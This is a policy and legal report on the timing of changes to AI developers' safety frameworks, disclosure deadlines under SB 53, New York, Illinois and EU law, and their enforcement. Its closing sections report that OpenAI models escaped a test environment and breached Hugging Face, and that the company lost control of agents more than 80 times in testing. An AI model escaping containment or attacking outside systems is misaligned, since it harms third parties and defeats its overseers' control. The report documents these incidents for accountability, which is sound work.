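| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Effective 14 May 2025 | Same day, by Anthropic's dating | Narrows protection against insiders |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) both tightened and loosened the company's rules. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On its update page, Anthropic describes this version as "minor updates" and doesn't mention the removal, which it lists in the policy's changelog.

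A similar omission attracted attention when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, a higher level of safeguards. The outlet later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change, although the page linking to that copy did not explicitly highlight it. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but a reader who relied on that page would have missed it.

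The cover of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has a "last updated" date of 15 April, which could be the day the company approved the text, finished editing it or began to follow it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change on 16 April in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, so the document was public within about a day of the date on its cover. It is unclear whether OpenAI published the document before acting on it.

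Goldman and Kahn's main finding was that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The Decoder reported that under the new text OpenAI could also adjust its safeguards as long as overall risk did not increase, and that the company committed to publishing reports on how well those safeguards worked.

Anthropic's version 2.2 more clearly loosened its framework. Previously, the only insiders that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to address were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded any insider who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it.

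Anthropic's update page dates the change 14 May, the day it took effect. Claude Opus 4 launched later that month, so outsiders had days at most to respond beforehand. Anthropic kept its promise to publish changes before applying them if it posted the new text earlier on 14 May, but the dates are not precise enough to show whether it did.

### Revisions since SB 53 applied

Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since 1 January 2026. Google DeepMind has published one new version of its framework, and OpenAI has announced a rewrite. The companies have not disclosed approval dates for these changes.

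| Revision | Effective date | Publication | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Same day | Makes commitments to delay conditional on competitors, and adds regular risk reports |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Same day, by Anthropic's dating | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Not established | 17 April 2026 | Not established |
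| Anthropic's policy, version 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Same day, by Anthropic's dating | Gives the Trust more control over outside review |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Probably the same day | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same day, by Anthropic's dating | Narrows staff access to full risk reports and requires disclosure of redactions |
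| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Pending | Announced 18 August 2026 | New text apparently not yet published |

**Anthropic's version 3.0** has the best-documented publication date, because Anthropic (2026) announced it in a post dated 24 February, the day it took effect. Williams and Freund explain that earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay mainly when it has a significant lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures.

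On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for a year, although the timing could suggest that the company rewrote the policy because a model was about to reach the threshold.

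The public got no advance notice, but it may have seen the new text before Anthropic relied on the most important change. That change loosened the company's commitment to prepare for a future in which it paused while less careful rivals continued. In version 3.4, Anthropic still described that situation as one that "has not yet arisen". If that is right, critics have had months to object before the change is first used.

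Versions 3.1 to 3.4 soon followed version 3.0. Readers of version 3.0 had pointed out that its threshold for automated research was unclear, because a doubling of progress could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. The readers' comments improved the policy, but only after the unclear text had been in force for five weeks. Readers might have caught the problem earlier if Anthropic had held a comment period before version 3.0 took effect.

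Versions 3.1 and 3.2 were each in force for 27 days. If the 30-day rule had applied to them, Anthropic could have published each one three days after replacing it and still met the deadline. A real developer has therefore revised its policy at close to the pace of the company in the earlier example, which always publishes outdated rules.

One change in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework lets a risk report describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff need not rush to analyse recent developments. Anthropic first used this change in its next report, which it published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. The new rule had been public for about five weeks when the report came out.

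Another change in version 3.4 would be much harder to observe. Anthropic had previously shared complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. In version 3.0, the company had presented wide internal access as a check on excessive redaction, because employees could object if the public version left out something important. Only people inside Anthropic would know when it first withheld a complete report from some staff with that clearance.

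It is not publicly known whether the 30-day rule applied to these versions. The rule did not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy itself if Anthropic is right that the policy is separate from its statutory framework. It would have applied if the company had made a matching material change to the Frontier Compliance Framework, but no dated revision of that document is publicly known.

If a court treated the voluntary policy as part of the statutory framework and counted the deadline from the effective date, Anthropic would have met it. If the court counted from adoption, the answer would depend on when the board approved each version. Anthropic would have met the deadline for version 3.0 if the board approved it on or after 25 January.

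On 24 March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had released the update to staff in February, between 24 and 51 days earlier. The update mostly helped employees, by adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. The delay is not evidence of a missed deadline, because the update did not revise a safety framework. But it shows that a company can give staff a new policy weeks before the public sees it, even when it has little reason to hide the change.

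OpenAI published its **Frontier Governance Framework** as a new document on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 began to apply. It is unclear which document served as its California framework before then. It may have been the Preparedness Framework, which was the subject of a dispute in February over OpenAI's compliance with SB 53. If so, the switch to a new framework was probably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Whether it met that deadline would depend on when it adopted the text.

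**OpenAI** had already changed several safety practices while it was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. One of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, OpenAI cited that incident and early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

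OpenAI continued to use its existing framework in the meantime, and classified Astra as Critical under it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. By 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and regarded training frontier models without live internet access as responsible. It does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by that date.

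These changes mostly tightened OpenAI's safeguards, so few people would have wanted OpenAI to delay them. The public knew that a rewrite was coming but could not comment on thresholds it had not seen. It is uncertain whether the 30-day rule applied, because that depends on whether the new reviews changed OpenAI's statutory framework or only its internal procedures.

The 30-day rule applied to version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework only if the company uses that document to comply with SB 53, which has not been established. Even then, the publication date alone would not show whether Google met the deadline.

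This section includes no revisions by **Meta or SpaceXAI** because none has clear enough dates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place and SpaceXAI, which it lists as xAI, down from fourth to seventh. The index ranks companies on many aspects of their conduct, so a change in rank is not evidence that a framework changed.

### Why outsiders often cannot measure the interval

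To check whether a company met the 30-day deadline, an outsider needs to know when the company made the change and when it published it. The date of the change is usually harder to find, because boards and executives approve frameworks in private, and none of the companies discussed here has published an approval date.

An effective date printed on the cover helps only if the company began following the new text on that day. If staff started using a looser threshold on 1 March, but the company published the revised framework on 25 April and gave 25 April as the effective date, readers would see no gap between the change and its disclosure, when the real gap was 55 days. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but its printed dates could not rule it out.

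Publication dates can be uncertain too, because the date on a website entry does not prove that the entry was there on that day. On Anthropic's update page, the entry for version 2.1 is in the past tense, unlike most of the later ones, so the company may have written or edited it afterwards. The evidence is better for version 3.3, because a copy of the page from Anthropic (2026) has a "last updated" date of 26 May, the day that version took effect. But a company usually overwrites such a date the next time it edits the page.

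The date on a web page may also not show when the framework last changed. In September 2026, OpenAI's page introducing its governance framework was still dated 28 May. The framework is a separate PDF, which the company could replace without changing the page.

Archived copies can narrow down a publication date but rarely pinpoint it. Suppose a company adopted a change on 1 March, and a web archive saved the old framework on 20 March and the new one on 5 April. The company published the change between 19 and 35 days after adopting it, so the copies don't show whether it met the 30-day deadline. More frequent captures would solve this problem, but checking the deadline would still require knowing the adoption date.

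Independent lists are even less precise. METR's *Published company policies* gives only the month of each version of Anthropic's policy, and it dates both version 3.1 and version 3.2 to April 2026. If an outsider knows only that a company adopted and published a change in the same month, publication could have taken anywhere from zero to 30 days, the full period the law allows.

The EU Code requires a dated changelog, but companies submit it to the AI Office in confidence. If companies also gave the dates of approval, first use and publication in their public changelogs, anyone could calculate the time between them. Anthropic already publishes an effective date and links to marked-up copies of several versions, so adding the approval date would take little work.

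### What the record can show about the law's effect

Anthropic's published dates show no clear change in timing after SB 53 took effect. The company seems to have published new versions of its voluntary policy on their effective dates in both 2025 and 2026. Less than two months after the law took effect, it weakened its promise to publish in advance, but there is no evidence that the law was the reason. It also revised the policy more often, with five versions in 2026, up from two in 2025, partly because version 3.0 was a new and untested text that it soon had to clarify.

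This comparison is a poor test of the law because it depends on one company's voluntary policy. Anthropic was already publishing its revisions promptly, so the 30-day rule had little room to improve its disclosure. The rule is more likely to affect developers that would otherwise publish late or not at all, but their revisions are also the least likely to have reliable dates.

The record also leaves out changes that nobody outside the company has noticed. If a developer loosened its statutory framework and never published the new text, its website would look the same as if it had changed nothing. A list of published revisions will therefore make compliance look better than it is. The list can also understate the law's effect, because it doesn't show when a company drops a plan to loosen a safeguard to avoid justifying the change publicly.

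The law's clearest effect so far is that statutory frameworks exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both linked theirs to the new legal requirements.

More evidence of how developers disclose changes may come soon. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must review and update its framework at least once a year. A company that had its framework in place on 1 January 2026 should therefore complete its first review by about the start of 2027. If the review leads to a material change, the company must publish the new text and a justification, but the law does not require it to disclose when it adopted the change.

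## Who can enforce the timing rules, and whether anyone can stop a change

No authority in California, New York, Illinois or the EU has an express power to suspend a framework change before it takes effect. The state attorneys general can seek penalties if a developer publishes a change late or breaks its framework. The European Commission can impose fines, restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

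| | Authority that automatically receives a changed framework | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | None, unless a new rule requires it | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, from 2028 | None | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
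| EU | AI Office, if the developer has signed the Code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who would notice a late disclosure

California's attorney general, like everyone else, normally learns of a framework change from the company's website. If the company doesn't publish the change, only people inside it know. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special whistleblower protections to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on the company's testing team would probably qualify, and could report an unpublished change through a state hotline. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

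A company's directors may also find out, because they must see the reports from its anonymous internal channel at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also give the legislature a yearly summary of covered employees' reports to the state, but the summary need not separate complaints about frameworks from other complaints.

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will receive one regular document that could contain signs of a change. Section 1422 requires large developers to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to the National Law Review, current state guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter. If a developer's summary used a threshold missing from its published framework, the office would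 have a reason to ask questions.

The AI Office is better placed to spot a late notice, because the Code requires a changelog with the date of each change, which the Office can compare with the day it received the update. It cannot do this if the developer never sends the update. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, businesses that build products on a model can complain to the Office about a suspected infringement, though they would rarely know of an unpublished framework change.

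### Penalties in the three states

SB 53 attaches penalties to four kinds of failure by a large developer:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

The first covers a late framework. It probably also covers a framework that a company publishes on time but without a justification, because the document would not be "compliant". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

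New York and Illinois list the same failures, and Illinois adds failing to have the required audit. Both laws state that they do not give private parties a right to sue. The Illinois figures come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill.

None of the three laws specifies whether each day of delay is a separate violation. A company that publishes six months late may therefore have committed only one violation, the same as a company that publishes a day late, although a court could treat the longer delay as more severe. If the company in the earlier example published its change of 1 March 2027 on 30 April, about a month late, it would face at most $2 million for a first violation in California and New York together. Every large developer has annual group revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty in each state is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

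The penalty could be higher if the delay accompanied another failure, such as releasing a model in breach of the framework. New York's law does not specify whether a "subsequent" violation must follow a court ruling on the first violation or only the first violation itself.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would apply the current maximums to each day of a violation, so the maximum penalty would grow with the length of a delay. A repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

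### How EU fines reach a company that breaks the Code

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Commission its power to fine, and the Code has no penalties of its own. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds requested information, refuses access to a model for evaluation, or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine for a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

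Missing the Code's five-day deadline is not on that list, but it could still lead to a fine indirectly. A signatory that does not follow the Code cannot easily rely on it to show that it meets its duties under Article 55, so it may have to show this in another way. The Commission can also formally request the missing framework, and could fine the company up to 3% of turnover if it refused or supplied misleading information. When setting the amount of any fine, the Commission must take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

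A company that has not signed the Code faces the same maximum fine, but it has no five-day deadline to miss.

### Stopping a change and stopping a model

The Commission's strongest powers apply to models. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply.

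The Commission could use these powers to undo the effect of a framework change without suspending the change. If the company dropped its outside testers, for example, the Commission might conclude that a particular model was too risky without them and require further safeguards. But it would first need to learn of the change and evaluate the model, and by then the new framework would usually be in force.

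A binding commitment is the closest thing to a freeze. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. If the company had made such a binding commitment to keep using outside testers, rewriting its framework would not release it.

The three state laws contain no comparable power over models. SB 53 provides for injunctions only for employees who face retaliation, but it preserves remedies under other laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If a company missed the 30-day deadline, the attorney general could argue that this was an unlawful practice and ask the court to order publication. New York's attorney general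 has a similar power against repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business.

This route works poorly against a change that a company discloses on time, because loosening a framework does not in itself violate SB 53. The attorney general would have to argue that the looser rule was so dangerous that following it was an unfair practice or a public nuisance. That argument is possible but untested for framework changes. The attorney general could make it before the change took effect only if someone revealed the plan.

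### Enforcing a developer's own promise to publish first

A developer can commit itself to giving prior notice by writing that duty into the part of its statutory framework that covers updates, because the state laws penalise a developer that does not comply with its own framework. Suppose that under a developer's framework, no change takes effect until 14 days after publication. If the developer published a looser text on 1 March and released an untested model under it on 3 March, it would be in breach, even though the statutory deadline was four weeks away.

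The weakness of such a promise is that the company can amend it. Its board might delete the 14-day clause and drop outside testing in the same vote. The company would argue that a board can repeal what it adopted, and that the new text became its framework as soon as the vote ended. The attorney general could answer that the clause applied to every change, including its own deletion, and that the company was legally bound by it when the board voted.

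The attorney general has the better argument, but a court would still have to decide when the changes take effect. If neither takes effect until 14 days after publication, the release on 3 March breaks the testing rule as well as the notice clause. If both take effect at once, the company has broken only the notice clause. It might then owe a single penalty of up to $1 million in California, which a company in a hurry to launch could decide to pay.

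A company willing to wait can lawfully avoid the problem. It could publish the deletion of the notice clause on 1 February, wait until 15 February for the deletion to take effect, drop its testers on 1 March and publish that change on 31 March. The public would have no prior notice that the company was dropping its testers. It would, however, have seen the clause's deletion and the company's justification for it, because the deletion is probably a material modification. A self-imposed notice clause therefore guarantees only that the public will learn in advance of the clause's own removal.

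The wording of the promise also matters. A clause about "changes to our safeguards" may not cover changes to the clause itself, and a statement that the company "aims" to publish first may not bind it at all. A promise to publish on or before the effective date, like the one in Anthropic's voluntary policy, lets the company publish that same day.

A promise in a voluntary policy is even harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements or on consumer protection law.

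### What New York could require under section 1429

The most likely source of an American rule on prior notice is Section 1429 of New York's law, which authorises DIGIT to adopt rules that implement the Act. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" (New York State Senate, 2026).

That example strongly supports requiring developers to send DIGIT each new version on the day they adopt it. Developers would still have 30 days to publish, but there would be an independent record of when they adopted each version. Outsiders now lack such a record, and the attorney general would need one to prove that a company published late.

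A rule requiring companies to send the text of a new framework 14 days *before* it takes effect would be more open to challenge. In its favour, the word "additional" lets DIGIT go beyond the duties already in the Act, and the list of examples is not exhaustive. But the legislature has already chosen a deadline of thirty days after a modification, and a company could argue that a rule delaying its use of a new framework is more than a reporting requirement.

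The history of the amended Act helps that company somewhat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul, when she signed the original version, objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments aligned it with California's law. But alignment cannot have been the only aim, because California's law has no equivalent of section 1429.

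DIGIT could probably defend a rule that required developers to give it confidential advance notice of changes, since this would not conflict with the deadline for telling the public. A rule that blocked a change until the public had seen it would be harder to defend, and one that required DIGIT's approval would be hardest, because the section refers to reporting and publication, not permission.

Another possible route is the registration requirement in section 1428. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew after a material change to the information in it. The statement covers details including the company's owners and contacts, but must also contain "all the information required by the office". If DIGIT required the version number and date of the framework, the company might have to renew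 its statement after a material change to the framework. This would be an ambitious use of a registration form, and the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

No proposed or final rule on framework changes was publicly known by early December 2026. The National Law Review's guide to the Act describes the registration portal and the quarterly deadlines but no such rule. The Paypers reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University would help DIGIT review the frameworks "submitted by companies". The Act does not require companies to submit their frameworks, so DIGIT may plan to require copies or ask companies to provide them voluntarily.

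### What Illinois's audits could detect

From 2028, Illinois's yearly audits could reveal when a company adopted a change, a date that outsiders usually cannot find. An auditor can ask for board minutes, internal messages and earlier drafts. If these showed that the board adopted a new framework on 1 March 2028, and the company published it on 20 May, the auditor would know that the company had missed the 30-day deadline by 50 days.

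The auditor could use the same records to find a change that the company left unpublished because it seemed immaterial, or one that the company reversed before the deadline. The records could also disprove a claim that the company had adopted a looser text before a disputed release. The auditor must also assess internal controls, so it could criticize a company that has no reliable way of recording framework versions, even if it found no late disclosure.

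The bill protects the auditor's independence in some respects. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The findings would be published long after the change, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the yearly report and then gives the developer 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A change made in early 2028 might not appear in a published report until 2029. The report must address whether the developer "substantially complied", so an auditor might decide that a delay of a few days was too minor to mention.

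The developer must also send the redacted report to the Illinois attorney general, who could use it to seek a penalty. California's attorney general could read the published copy, and the same late disclosure would often also violate California's rule.

New York may adopt a similar check. A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received on 29 July would require a yearly report from an outside verifier on whether each large developer had complied with its framework. The verifier would also identify parts of the framework that were too vague to assess, which could discourage companies from using general wording to avoid later disclosures. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would not have to check compliance with the 30-day rule.

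### Complaints and cases up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known penalty for a late or missing framework disclosure. The duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. California's attorney general could be investigating a case without announcing it.

The best-known allegation under SB 53 is the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have required extra safeguards. According to Nolan, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less advanced model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

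Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. If OpenAI had formally revised its framework to match its narrower reading just before the release, it could probably have released the model lawfully and published the revised framework up to 30 days later.

California's largest case against an AI developer so far relies on other laws. After OpenAI models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face in July, the state opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI and did not mention framework changes.

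California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and argues in part that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. It seeks injunctions, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The state also alleges that OpenAI told it the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

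OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address its models' behaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). But Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

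News coverage of the suit describes no separate claim under SB 53. That law does not directly require safe testing, so it would help the state mainly if OpenAI had broken its own framework, made a misleading statement or failed to report a qualifying incident. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, the attorney general could more easily act against a company that advertises a voluntary safety policy it has stopped following.

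Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing frontier models unless it met conditions that included outside supervision, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would apply regardless of what OpenAI's safety framework allowed, so it would not decide when a change to the framework may take effect.
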